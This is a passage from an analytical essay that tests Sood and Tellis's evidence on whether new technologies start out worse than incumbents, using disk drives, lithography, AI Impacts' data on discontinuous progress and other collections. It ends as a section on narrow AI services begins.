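The coefficients also fit badly with the table. They are −3.02 for newcomer firms and −2.60 for a low start, which together imply that a technology a newcomer introduces from below has a hazard about 280 times lower than one an established firm introduces from above. In the table, each of these groups has eight technologies, two of which caused firm disruption.

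The result for price looks even less reliable. Sood and Tellis find that a lower price than the incumbent's raises the hazard of firm disruption, and call this the one respect in which disruption theory is right. Only four of the 36 technologies were cheaper when they entered, so at most four of the disruptions can have come from cheaper technologies. With four events, the standard error of a yes-or-no variable can't be much below 0.5, but the published figures imply 0.06. The software may have treated each year of a technology's life as independent evidence, which would make the results look far more certain than they are. In their 2014 article, Sood and Tellis put less weight on price, writing that it mattered less than quality and that expensive technologies also succeeded when they were superior.

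Sood and Tellis tested the model by removing one technology at a time, fitting the model to the other 35, and predicting from the missing technology's characteristics at entry whether it would cause firm disruption. The model correctly predicted 5 of the 8 disruptions (63%) and correctly classified 20 of the 28 other technologies (71%), with false alarms for the remaining 8. Its predictions of disruption were therefore right 5 times out of 13, or 38%, compared with 22% for random guessing. However, Sood and Tellis chose the cutoff for predicting a disruption to balance missed disruptions against false alarms, which may make the result look better than it is.

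The simple counts suggest a more interesting pattern than the model does:

| | Entered from below | Entered from above |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 17 | 19 |
| Overtook the incumbent in performance | 6 | 14 |
| Also caused firm disruption | 5 | 3 |

(A technology that enters from above should lead from its first day, so it is odd that only 14 of the 19 count as overtaking. The other five may be the first technologies in their markets, with nothing to overtake.)

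Most technologies that started low never caught up. Of the six that did, five caused firm disruption, compared with 3 of the 14 that overtook from above. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. The gap fits Christensen's idea that established firms underestimate a rival technology that looks poor at first. His account of who brings such technologies to market fits less well, since established firms were the first to sell three of the five low starters that caused disruption.

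## Does the answer depend on what is measured and which technologies are counted?

The answer depends heavily on how performance is measured, and much less on how finely researchers divide technologies. Sood and Tellis use a single measure in each market, and 47% of their technologies started out worse on it. If a higher price also counts as worse, the share in their data rises to 94%.

### Smaller disk drives

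Sood and Tellis treat all magnetic storage as one technology, so their study leaves out the smaller disk drives on which Christensen based his theory.

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) compares two typical disk drives of 1981. One was an 8-inch drive, the standard in minicomputers, which were small enough to stand beside a desk. The other was a 5.25-inch drive that had been on the market for less than a year.

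| Measure | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive | Which was better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes | 8-inch, by 6 times |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds | 8-inch, by about 5 times |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 | 8-inch, by 4 times |
| Price per drive | $3,000 | $2,000 | 5.25-inch, by a third |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches | 5.25-inch, by nearly 4 times |
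| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds | 5.25-inch, by 3.5 times |

The two sets of prices agree, since $3,000 for 60 megabytes is $50 each and $2,000 for 10 is $200 each.

Each drive was better on three of the six measures. The smaller drive was worse on the three that minicomputer makers cared about: capacity, access time and price per megabyte. It was better on size, weight and price per drive, which makers of desktop computers cared about more.

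Whether the small drive was better on price and size also depends on how much storage a buyer needed. Someone who wanted 60 megabytes would have needed six small drives, which together cost $12,000, weighed 36 pounds and took up 900 cubic inches, so the small drive's advantages in price, weight and size all disappear. But someone who needed only 10 megabytes would have left most of an 8-inch drive empty and paid $300 per megabyte used, compared with $200 for the small drive.

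The same thing had happened one generation earlier, with 8-inch drives. Christensen reports that they at first cost more per megabyte than the 14-inch drives used in mainframes, the large computers that served whole organisations. Yet a trade article from about 1980, in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2016), describes 8-inch drives as more cost-effective for capacities under 100 megabytes. Both statements can be true, because small customers had little use for the extra capacity of a larger drive, even if each megabyte was cheaper.

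Many desktop users had never owned a hard disk. Christensen and colleagues call this "new-market disruption", in which a product is sold to people who would otherwise go without one. The first 5.25-inch hard drive, launched by Seagate in 1980, held 5 megabytes, according to the Computer History Museum's *1980*. That was far too little for a minicomputer, but a big improvement for someone whose floppy disks each held less than a megabyte.

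Sood and Tellis measure computer memory in megabytes per square inch of recording surface, a measure that none of these figures uses. Seagate's 10-megabyte drive had two disks, and so four surfaces. Even if data covered only a quarter of each surface, the drive stored less than half a megabyte per square inch, compared with about 1.5 for IBM's best mainframe drive. If Sood and Tellis had counted the 5.25-inch drive as a technology, it would therefore have entered below incumbent performance on their measure too.

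### What a finer count would do

If Sood and Tellis had counted each smaller disk size as a new technology, the share of low starts would have risen only a little. Christensen describes five sizes that followed the 14-inch drive, each with less capacity than the one before when it first appeared:

- The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, when mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400.
- The first 5.25-inch drives held 5 to 10 megabytes, when minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60.
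- Seagate's 3.5-inch prototypes held 20 megabytes, when its desktop customers wanted 40 to 60.
- The 2.5-inch and 1.8-inch drives continued the pattern.

Adding all five to the 17 low starts gives 22 out of 41, or 54%.

But a researcher who counts new designs should also count new components, and most of those improved on what came before. Christensen says most technological changes in disk drives were sustaining and names about ten, including thin-film heads, better recording codes and faster motors. He counts only four of the five smaller sizes as disruptive. The exception, the 2.5-inch drive, held less than a 3.5-inch drive but went to laptop makers who already cared more about weight and power use. Adding four low starts and ten high ones to the original 36 gives 21 out of 50, or 42%.

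This count is rough, because Christensen classifies an innovation by whether it kept up the industry's usual rate of improvement, not by how the first product performed. Still, the two versions of the finer count fall on either side of the original 47% and are only 12 percentage points apart. Counting every small improvement would probably greatly reduce the share of low starts. Sood and Tellis's choice of unit therefore doesn't explain why low starts look less common than Foster and Utterback expected.

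The choice of unit may matter more when asking which firms introduce worse products. Two years after the first 8-inch drives, four of the six firms making them were newcomers, and for 5.25-inch drives the share was 80%. Among Sood and Tellis's platform technologies, 17 started below the incumbent's performance, and newcomers were the first to sell only 8 of them. One possible reason is that a new firm can assemble a smaller drive from standard parts, as most of the new drive makers did, but can't so easily develop a new scientific principle.

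The disk drive evidence is less one-sided than those shares suggest. The trade article estimates that IBM shipped 13,600 of the 8-inch drives sold in 1979, and the only two other makers shipped 2,900 combined. IBM had invented the disk drive, so an established firm supplied about 82% of the first full year's output. Christensen's account concentrates on the newcomers that sold 8-inch drives to other companies, whereas IBM also built drives for its own computers. A count of firms gives a small newcomer as much weight as IBM, and a count by first sale might well have credited the 8-inch drive to IBM.

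### Worse and more expensive

Many readers of Christensen expect a new technology to be worse but cheaper. Sood and Tellis quote his book as calling disruptive technologies "typically simpler, cheaper, easier, and more convenient". In their data, only 12% of the technologies that started out worse were cheaper than the incumbent, and 11% of those that started out better:

| | Cheaper than the incumbent | More expensive | Total |
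|---|---|---|---|
| Entered from below | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Entered from above | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Total | 4 | 32 | 36 |

"Worse but cheaper" therefore describes two technologies out of 36. The evidence on price is much stronger than the evidence on performance because the split is so lopsided. A 95% interval for the share of low starters that were cheaper runs from 3% to 34%, so even the upper bound is well below the majority that "typically" implies. Sood and Tellis repeat in the abstract of their final article that technologies with low starts "are not cheaper than older technologies".

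Christensen's defenders reply that a disruptive product needn't be cheap if it is smaller or more convenient. The early 3.5-inch drives held less than 5.25-inch drives and cost more per megabyte, but laptop makers paid extra for a drive that was light and hard to break.

The other reply is that "cheaper" is ambiguous. Sood and Tellis code a technology as low-priced if it was "priced lower" than the dominant one when it entered, but their definition doesn't specify whether that means the price of a whole product or the price for a given amount of performance. The 5.25-inch drive was a third cheaper as a whole product but four times as expensive for the same performance. Running costs complicate the comparison further. A 60-watt bulb that lasts 1,000 hours uses 60 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $9, several times the price of the bulb, so a more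 efficient lamp could easily cost less overall despite a higher purchase price.

These ambiguities could change the coding of some technologies, but they would have to change a great many to make low prices typical.

### A version of the common view that survives

Utterback claimed that when a new technology appears, the established one generally performs better *or* costs less. Sood and Tellis didn't test this version, but the table above can be used to test it. The established technology performed better in 17 cases, and it performed worse but cost less in another 17. The other two new technologies were both better and cheaper from the start, so Utterback's claim holds for 34 of 36 cases, or 94%.

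Excluding the first technology in each market hardly changes this result. There are at most two exceptions, so the claim would still hold for at least 27 of the remaining 29 technologies, or 93%.

Utterback's description is easy to satisfy because a new technology fits it by being either worse or more expensive than the incumbent. If each technology had a 50% chance of being worse and, independently, a 50% chance of being more expensive, 75% would fit. The actual share is 94%, and the excess over 75% comes entirely from price, since 32 of the 36 technologies cost more than the incumbent. The data therefore support the rule that new platform technologies usually start out more expensive, not that they usually perform worse. They also suggest that Downes and Nunes's "big bang" products, which are better and cheaper from launch, are rare among platform technologies.

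### Performance per dollar

Buyers often care about how much performance they get for their money, and dividing performance by price could turn many high starts into low ones. A technology that is both worse and dearer must also be worse per dollar, and one that is both better and cheaper must be better per dollar. The other combinations could go either way. A new technology that performs better but costs more is better per dollar only if:

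new performance / old performance > new price / old price

A printer with twice the resolution at five times the price, for example, starts out better on resolution and worse on resolution per dollar.

This is enough to set limits on the share of the 36 technologies that entered from below on performance per dollar, without more price data. The 15 that were worse and more expensive certainly did, and the two that were better and cheaper certainly entered from above. The other 19 are uncertain, so the share is between 42% (15 of 36) and 94% (34 of 36). That range is too wide to show whether the common view holds on this measure.

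Sood and Tellis narrowed the range for one market. They repeated their analysis of printers with resolution per dollar and found that four of the five technologies entered from below. The trajectories crossed only once, when inkjet printers overtook dot-matrix printers in 1987. (Their text and their table disagree about which of two technologies from newcomers, the pen plotter or the thermal printer, entered from above, but the total is the same in both.)

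They conclude that the pattern is very similar to the one for absolute performance. That's true of who introduced the technologies and how seldom one overtook another, but not of where they started, since 80% started low here, compared with 47% for absolute performance. Five technologies are too few to settle the matter, because if the true share were 47%, a sample of five would still contain four or more low starters about 15% of the time.

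Sood and Tellis list as a limitation that they couldn't get performance per dollar for every technology in every year. This matters more than they suggest, because the answer depends on the years around a technology's first sale. Until someone finds prices for those years, 19 of the 36 technologies could be coded either way.

### Several attributes at once

Another option is to combine several attributes into one score, but then the result depends on how much weight each gets. Take just capacity and size in the 1981 disk drives. If *w* is the weight on capacity, a simple score for the new drive is:

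score = w × ln(new capacity / old capacity) + (1 − w) × ln(old volume / new volume)

A positive score means the new drive is better overall. Because the score uses logarithms, doubling capacity counts as much as halving volume when the weights are equal.

For the 5.25-inch drive, the capacity term is ln(10/60), or −1.79, and the volume term is ln(566/150), or 1.33. The score is zero when *w* is about 0.43, so a buyer will judge the new drive worse if they put more weight than that on capacity and better if they put less. Technical facts about the drives cannot settle which weight is right.

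Researchers can estimate such weights from what customers bought, but the weights change over time. Sood and Tellis find that a new technology almost always introduces a new dimension of competition, such as compactness for LCD screens or screen size for plasma. Buyers can't have given much weight to an attribute that no product yet offered. A score based on weights from just before a technology's launch would therefore tend to make it look worse than a score based on weights from ten years later.

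This finding also means that nearly every new technology starts out better at something. Since 34 of the 36 also started out worse in either performance or price, a writer who can pick the measure afterwards can describe almost any new technology as starting out better or worse. Sood and Tellis avoid that problem by using one measure for every technology in a market. But their measure for lighting has to cover more than a century, during which buyers' priorities changed.

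MIT Sloan Management Review lists Sood and Tellis's 2005 article among the few published quantitative tests of Christensen's theory, none of which confirmed it. It also reports Christensen's reply that statistical studies use blunt measures and that closer study of cases supports the theory. His criticism of the measures is partly fair here, since Sood and Tellis did not code the size of the performance gap. But case studies give a researcher even more freedom to choose a measure that fits the theory.

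### Technologies that firms never launched

Sood and Tellis can only record technologies that reached the market. If firms hold back weak prototypes until they improve, those technologies will perform better than new technologies in general.

Suppose engineers build prototypes of 100 new technologies, and 80 perform worse than the incumbent. Firms launch 25% of the worse ones and 90% of the better ones, which puts 20 worse technologies and 18 better ones on the market. About 53% of the launched technologies therefore start out worse than the incumbent, compared with 80% of the prototypes.

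The calculation can also run backwards. The odds that a launched technology is worse equal the odds for prototypes multiplied by the launch rate for worse ones and divided by the launch rate for better ones. Sood and Tellis's figures of 17 and 19 then imply the following:

| How often firms launch better prototypes, compared with worse ones | Share of prototypes that were worse |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 47% |
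| Twice as often | 64% |
| 4.5 times as often | 80% |
| 10 times as often | 90% |

Nobody knows the launch rates for these markets, but a ratio of two or three seems plausible. If so, Foster and Utterback's view could hold for technologies in the laboratory but not for those on sale.

Whether counting only launched technologies is a flaw depends on the question. A company that wants to know how a rival's new product will compare at launch needs the share of launched technologies that enter below the incumbent, and leaving out those that never launched doesn't bias that share. An investor looking at a prototype needs the share among prototypes, which is probably higher.

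One result in Sood and Tellis's data is weak evidence about selection. Digitopoly's *Do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013) argues that most new technologies perform worse on key dimensions and always will, and that established firms have more to lose than newcomers by trying them out in their products. If that were the main influence on launches, newcomers' technologies should start out worse more often than those of established firms. In the data, they started out worse slightly less often, though the samples are too small to rule out the argument.

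Firms also choose how long to keep improving a technology before they sell it. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, argue that an S-curve is the outer edge of many possible paths rather than a fixed property of a technology, and that the path depends on whether a start-up keeps exploring alternatives or exploits what it already has. On this view, two start-ups using the same scientific principle could enter with one below the incumbent's performance and the other above it, simply because the second spent three more years in the laboratory. Performance at entry would then depend partly on a firm's patience and funding.

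Rules can also affect the choice. A firm can sell a crude gadget to enthusiasts, but in most countries today it can't sell a painkiller until trials have shown that it works. Two markets with equally good prototypes could therefore have quite different shares of technologies that enter below incumbent performance.

### Forgotten products

Some technologies sell badly and disappear from the record. If most of them performed worse than the incumbent, leaving them out would make entry below incumbent performance look rarer than it is. Sood and Tellis address this with a rule to include every platform technology ever sold.

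The rule helps only if Sood and Tellis found every technology. Their six display technologies don't include electronic paper, which forms an image by moving charged pigment particles, although Sony was selling an e-reader with such a screen in 2004. That screen had about 28,000 pixels per square inch, fewer than the best LCD monitor, so it would have counted as another technology that entered with lower performance. Sood and Tellis could reply that an e-reader isn't a monitor, but researchers could define the market in several ways.

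The platform rule excludes other forgotten products. Wire recorders, for example, stored sound on steel wire and sold well for a few years after the Second World War, until tape replaced them. Wire and tape both store sound magnetically, so they count as one technology. Wire can still affect the coding, because the first magnetic recorders on sale used it, decades before tape. Sood and Tellis's appendix describes magnetic music recording as tape. If they also dated its entry from tape, they left out the years when magnetic recording was at its crudest.

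The claim that new technologies usually start out worse would be well supported only if Sood and Tellis had missed many that did. They would have to have missed 21 such technologies, and none that started out better or equal, to raise the share from 47% to two-thirds. Reaching three-quarters would require 40, which is more than the total number of technologies they found.

### Can anyone check the coding?

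This can be checked only partly. Sood and Tellis's working paper names its types of source and gives percentages for the whole sample, but it codes individual technologies only for the five lighting technologies and for the printers on resolution per dollar. Neither the working paper nor its supplement page on the journal's website points to an open dataset, and no independent team seems to have published a recoding of all 36 technologies.

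By contrast, Christensen took his 1981 figures from *Disk/Trend Report*, an industry publication, so anyone with the back issues can check them. He also assembled specifications for every disk drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. That database covers only one industry, but within that industry it is as complete as Sood and Tellis's.

Sood and Tellis changed their list of technologies between versions of their work. They dropped lighting and painkillers from the 2005 article after reviewers raised concerns, then brought both markets back in the 2011 study. Their list for the other four markets grew from 14 technologies to 23. Some of the additions are probably old technologies, such as punched cards, that didn't suit the earlier study. Even so, an outsider following the same rules might well produce a different list.

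The working paper's appendix also misdescribes some technologies. It swaps how two kinds of painkiller work, saying that opioids block the enzymes that cause inflammation and that anti-inflammatory drugs imitate the body's own painkilling chemicals. It also says that electroluminescent screens switch liquid crystals, which is how LCDs work. Electroluminescent screens actually use a material that glows under a voltage. If the appendix were right, the two kinds of screen would share a scientific principle and count as one technology. These mistakes may not have affected how the technologies were coded, but they are a good reason to want the underlying figures.

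Product specifications allow a partial check, covering 13 of the 36 technologies, in lighting, storage and displays. They show that eight entered below the incumbent's performance and five above. If Sood and Tellis coded those 13 the same way, only 9 of the other 23 (39%) entered from below. Those 23 include technologies in printers, painkillers, data transfer and music recording, where an independent check would be most useful.

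Random coding mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a strong tendency for new technologies to start out worse. If 80% really did start out worse, and Sood and Tellis miscoded one in five in each direction, they would still have found about 68%. To get 47%, they would have had to miscode more than half of the technologies. Errors that all ran in one direction would be more serious. If ten of the 19 technologies coded as high starters were really low ones, for instance, the true share would be 75%.

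A published table of each new technology's performance and price at first sale, alongside the incumbent's, would settle most of these doubts. It would also address Christensen's complaint about blunt measures, because readers could see how far behind each technology started.

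## Do other collections of technologies show the same pattern?

Other collections also include many technologies that started out better than the incumbent, so Sood and Tellis aren't alone in finding exceptions to the common view. But we can't use these collections to estimate how often new technologies start below the incumbent, because researchers assembled them for other purposes and rarely recorded how each technology performed when it first went on sale.

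### Seven threatened industries

Cooper and Schendel, who described new technologies as crude and expensive at first, looked for established industries that faced a new rival. They studied seven such rivals, which were diesel locomotives, jet engines, transistors, ballpoint pens, electric razors, nuclear power plants and plastic substitutes for leather. Some of these, such as electric razors and the leather substitutes, never displaced the older product. But the list includes only technologies that an industry saw as a threat, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

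The ballpoint fits their description best. When ballpoints went on sale in New York in 1945, they cost $12.50 each and often skipped or smudged. Britain's Royal Air Force had already bought some for its crews because fountain pens leaked at altitude. Utterback and Acee, citing Cooper and Schendel, write that the ballpoint was at first more expensive than the fountain pen and only later became cheap enough to throw away.

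Some of the other technologies were "crude" only on certain measures. Diesel locomotives were several times more fuel-efficient than steam locomotives, but the early ones were weak, and railways mostly used them to move wagons around yards. Early transistors overheated easily and couldn't handle high radio frequencies, but they needed far less power than vacuum tubes.

### Starting at the top of the market

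Utterback and Acee set out to show that Christensen's pattern is only one of several. They sort new technologies by cost, by performance on the traditional measure, and by performance on some added measure that buyers come to value. That makes eight combinations, and they give an example of each:

| New technology | Old technology | Cost | Traditional performance | Added performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
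| Small disk drive | Larger disk drive | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Compact disc | Vinyl record | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Wafer board (panels of glued wood flakes) | Plywood | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Oriented strand board | Plywood | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Digital camera | Film camera | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Fuel injection | Carburettor | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Wartime substitutes, such as petrol from coal | Ordinary products | Higher | Lower | Lower |
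| Electronic calculator | Slide rule | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Half of these technologies performed better on the traditional measure because the table has one example of every combination. It would show half whatever the real share is, so it doesn't support Sood and Tellis's even split.

The examples do show that the other patterns exist. A slide rule gives about three digits. Hewlett-Packard's first pocket scientific calculator, in 1972, gave ten, but it cost $395 and needed batteries. Scientists used electronic calculators first, and simpler, cheaper models later reached everyone else. Fuel injection began in luxury and sports cars and then spread to ordinary ones. In both cases, a better and more expensive product started at the top of the market and moved down, the reverse of the route Christensen described.

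The largest group of technologies in Sood and Tellis's data was both better and more expensive than the incumbent, so this route may be common.

Utterback and Acee's examples of products that were both better and cheaper are less convincing. The first compact disc players cost hundreds of dollars, and the discs cost more than records, so "lower cost" was true only later. Oriented strand board was an improved version of wafer board, which had entered the market as an inferior product. It therefore counts as starting out better than plywood only if it is treated as a separate technology from wafer board.

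### Ten generations of chip-making machines

The best evidence of new technologies entering above incumbent performance comes from lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Rahul Kapoor, a professor at the Wharton School, and Ron Adner studied ten new lithography technologies introduced over about 40 years and interviewed about 30 industry experts. Kapoor told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that every new technology performed better than the existing one when it was introduced.

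If each of the ten had only the 53% chance of starting out better that Sood and Tellis's data imply, all ten would do so about once in 600 tries. Lithography must therefore differ from their markets in some way, and the physics suggests how. For a machine that projects a pattern through a lens, the smallest feature it can print is roughly:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process. Several generations differed mainly in using shorter-wavelength light. Moving from 436 to 365 nanometres makes features 16% smaller with the same lens. The new machine could therefore match the old one even if its lens had a numerical aperture up to 16% lower. Engineers who keep the same principle and change one part of the technology start with most of its accumulated improvements,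 which a wholly new principle lacks.

Sood and Tellis would count those generations as one platform technology, so the lithography result doesn't contradict their figures. It does suggest that counting each generation separately would find fewer technologies entering below incumbent performance.

"Better" can't mean finer resolution in every case, though. In the 1960s chipmakers used contact printers, which pressed a patterned mask against the silicon and gradually damaged it. Proximity printers, which arrived in the early 1970s, held the mask slightly away. The gap protected the mask but let the light spread, which limits the smallest feature to roughly:

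smallest feature = √(wavelength × gap)

A proximity printer with a wavelength of 0.4 micrometres and a gap of 10 micrometres would have a resolution of 2 micrometres. A contact printer, whose only gap is the thickness of the light-sensitive coating on the silicon, could resolve features well under 1 micrometre. Proximity printers therefore entered with worse resolution than the incumbent, though they caused less damage.

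Electron-beam machines had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They drew finer patterns than light could, but one spot at a time, so they processed far fewer wafers per hour. Chipmakers came to rely on them to make masks rather than to print chips in volume.

Some of the ten technologies never caught on. Kapoor describes one that arrived with three or four times the performance of its predecessor but lacked something users needed to benefit from it. He compares it to an excellent camera when shops sell only poor film. By his account, the new technology's own performance explained very little of how fast chipmakers adopted it. The readiness of everything around it and how much further the old technology could improve mattered more.

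The missing "film" also makes it harder to code whether a technology entered above or below the incumbent. Suppose an old machine prints features as small as 2 micrometres and a new one can print 0.5, but the new one needs a different coating, and the best available coating blurs features smaller than 2.5. The new machine enters above the incumbent if a researcher measures the machine alone, but below it if the researcher measures the finished chip, which most buyers care about.

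Christensen's 1992 study of disk drive components shows how long an old technology can keep improving. IBM began selling drives with new thin-film recording heads in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu stayed with the older ferrite heads for years and kept increasing storage density well past the limits many engineers had expected. The study covers one industry and provides more evidence about a component's progress after launch than about its performance at launch.

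Development costs may help explain why new components usually started out better while smaller drives started out worse. Utterback and Acee write that established firms would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on incremental improvements, while a new drive design needed only a few million. A firm that has spent that much on a part for its existing customers has little reason to ship it before it beats the old one, but a firm with a cheap new design needs only a few buyers who want something different.

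### Looking for sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts assembled a much broader collection to find out whether progress in AI was likely to be abrupt. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new performance − last performance) / past yearly progress − years since the last figure

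In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. It now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. When past progress was exponential, they compared growth rates instead of fixed yearly gains.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one worth at least a century. Many of these jumps came from patchy data, but ten events produced jumps of over a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

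Four of the ten were much bigger versions of older technologies. In four more, a new principle overtook the old one in a particular use, and the last two followed soon after a new principle appeared.

| Event | Improvement on the previous best | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 62.5 metres tall, up from 13 | Size |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | A short message took hours instead of over a week | Principle |
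| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | About five times as heavy | Size |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | A short message took minutes instead of over a week | Repeat of the first cable, which had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Fired shells about 25 miles high | Size |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times as fast as the fastest liner | Principle |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Main span nearly twice as long | Size, helped by a new theory of bridge design |
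| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, up from about 2 | Principle |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | Principle |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Worked at over 90 kelvin, up from about 30 | A second material of a recently discovered type |

(The Paris Gun's lead is uncertain. Grace puts the previous altitude record at about 1 mile, but AI Impacts lists a balloon that reached 4.5 miles in 1803.)

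The four bigger versions show little about how new technologies start out, because they scaled up existing ones. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous steamship that lost money for years because its owners could never fill its holds. The Paris Gun had extreme range but was too inaccurate to hit targets much smaller than a city.

The new principles are better evidence, and they show that a technology can enter a market far above the incumbent. But even in these cases, the result depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that speed, a 1,400-word message would have taken nine and a half days, long enough for a ship to carry it, so the cable was faster only for shorter messages. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful by weight, but Grace doesn't find that they were clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

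Jumps were also much more common on measures that weren't the main point of a product, such as the size of ships and the firing rate of guns. Grace calls these "features". The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. A very high start on a feature is therefore weak evidence of a high start on the product's main measure of performance.

### Why planes entered from above

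The first transatlantic flight shows how a technology can have a low start in one market and a high start in another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, much slower than an express train and about as fast as the best ocean liners. It couldn't compete with liners because it could fly only hundreds of feet at a time. By 1919, when planes could cross the Atlantic nonstop, they were about four times as fast as ships, but the transatlantic records don't show the sixteen years of improvement that came before.

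The formula for crossing times, which gives the date when a new technology catches up with the incumbent, also gives a rule for whether it enters above or below the incumbent's performance. Suppose the technology can't serve the market until it reaches some minimum on another measure, such as range. It enters below if it reaches that minimum before the catch-up date, and above if it reaches it afterward.

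Ballistic missiles were even less able to enter at a low speed. They coast for most of their flight, and Grace estimates that one has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Any ballistic missile that could make the crossing was therefore bound to enter at a much higher speed than the planes of the 1950s.

A forecaster could have predicted these jumps by tracking the new technology in its existing uses, but only by also knowing the minimum range required. Such minimums aren't always as easy to identify as the width of an ocean.

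### New principles that made no jump

AI Impacts found no jump from several famous new technologies. Optical fibre uses a different principle from copper cable, but the best available combination of bandwidth and distance grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015, without a jump of even ten years' progress. Penicillin caused no visible sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Grace notes that it doesn't seem to have cured many more of the people who took it than the previous drug did, but it was far less unpleasant.

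A smooth trend doesn't mean that the new technology started out worse than the old one. Fibre could have entered slightly above copper and stayed on the existing trend. The jump method detects only technologies that enter with very high performance, so it can't distinguish one that starts slightly better than the incumbent from one that starts slightly worse.

Jet-propelled cars show a second limitation of the evidence. In 1963 Craig Breedlove's jet car reached 407 miles an hour, about 3% faster than the record John Cobb had set with piston engines in 1947. The first jet record wasn't a jump relative to the long-run trend, but progress then sped up from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. Judging by these records, jets entered just above the incumbent and improved much faster.

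But Nathan Ostich's jet car, the *Flying Caduceus*, had attempted the record before Breedlove's and never matched Cobb's speed. A list of records leaves out a technology until it first sets a record, so jet cars seem to have started above the incumbent when they started below it. The same could be true of other trends in the collection. This makes AI Impacts' data nearly useless for counting low starts, though they are good for finding abrupt progress.

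Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, fit neither extreme. The first of the new ceramic superconductors, in 1986, worked at around 30 kelvin, modestly above the previous record. The material that worked at over 90 kelvin came a year later. Grace finds that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

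### An upper bound on jumps

AI Impacts' researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain big jumps, partly by asking other people for suggestions. They describe the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound for similar trends. If they were any good at spotting such trends, jumps will be far more common in their sample than among similar trends in general. The bound is loose because the researchers followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. They also chose which measures to track, and three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic account for four of the ten clearest events.

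Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had a jump of at least ten years. By coincidence, 53% of Sood and Tellis's technologies entered above the incumbent. The two figures don't confirm each other because they measure different things. A technology can enter above the incumbent without causing a jump, and a jump can come from something other than a new technology, such as a taller building.

Of 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, 12 (24%) seem to have had a big jump, based on a quick reading of each one's history. Nobody chose these technologies for their jumps. The share is below the 32% of AI Impacts' trends that had a clear jump of over a century, as one would expect if 32% is an upper bound. But the standards differ, since "big" here is a judgement rather than a calculation, and another reader might well count eight or 18.

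### Collections that track sales or growth

Some of the largest collections leave out performance entirely. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric examined dozens of substitutions, including margarine for butter and new steelmaking processes for old ones. As Utterback and colleagues explain, they tracked the new product's market share, F, and found that F / (1 − F) follows a roughly straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

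ln(F / (1 − F)) = c × (t − m)

Here c is the speed of the takeover, t is the date, and m is the date when the new product reaches half the market. For example, if a product's share rises from 5% to 10% in two years, c is about 0.37, and the product should reach 50% roughly six years after it reaches 10%. Fisher and Pry claimed that a forecaster could predict the rest of the takeover once the new product had 3% to 5% of the market.

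Every new product starts with no market share, however well it performs. A chart of Fisher and Pry's data therefore looks like the textbook picture of a new technology starting low and overtaking the old one, even if every new product was better from the start. People who confuse sales curves with performance curves could easily believe the common view that new technologies usually start out worse.

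Benson and Magee's patent method has a similar gap, because it estimates how fast a technology improves but not how well it performs at the start. Nobody seems to have published a newer dataset that records performance at first sale across many markets, so Sood and Tellis's 36 technologies remain the main source for counting how many technologies enter below incumbent performance.

| Collection | How researchers chose the cases | Evidence on starting performance |
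|---|---|---|
| Cooper and Schendel, seven new technologies | Each threatened an established industry | Mostly low starts, but several depend on the measure |
| Utterback and Acee, eight examples | One for each combination of cost and performance | High starts exist; no evidence on how common they are |
| Adner and Kapoor, ten lithography technologies | New technologies in one industry over about 40 years | Nearly all high starts, though most refined an existing principle |
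| Christensen, disk drive components | One industry | Little direct evidence; old components kept improving |
| AI Impacts, 38 trends | Looked likely to contain jumps | Some very high starts; low starts mostly invisible |
| Wikipedia's list, 50 technologies | Editors listed them for other reasons | Big jumps in perhaps a quarter; no count of low starts |
| Fisher and Pry, dozens of substitutions | New products taking over from old ones | None, because the data cover market share |

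## Should cheap narrow AI services be expected to start out inferior to general agents?

History gives little reason to expect, as a rule, that cheap narrow AI services will start out inferior to general agents, and the evidence from six recent AI cases is mixed. When developers built a narrow system on top of a strong general model, it started out better at its task than the best general system at the time. Narrow systems built from a small model to run cheaply usually started out worse.

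### Many services in place of one agent

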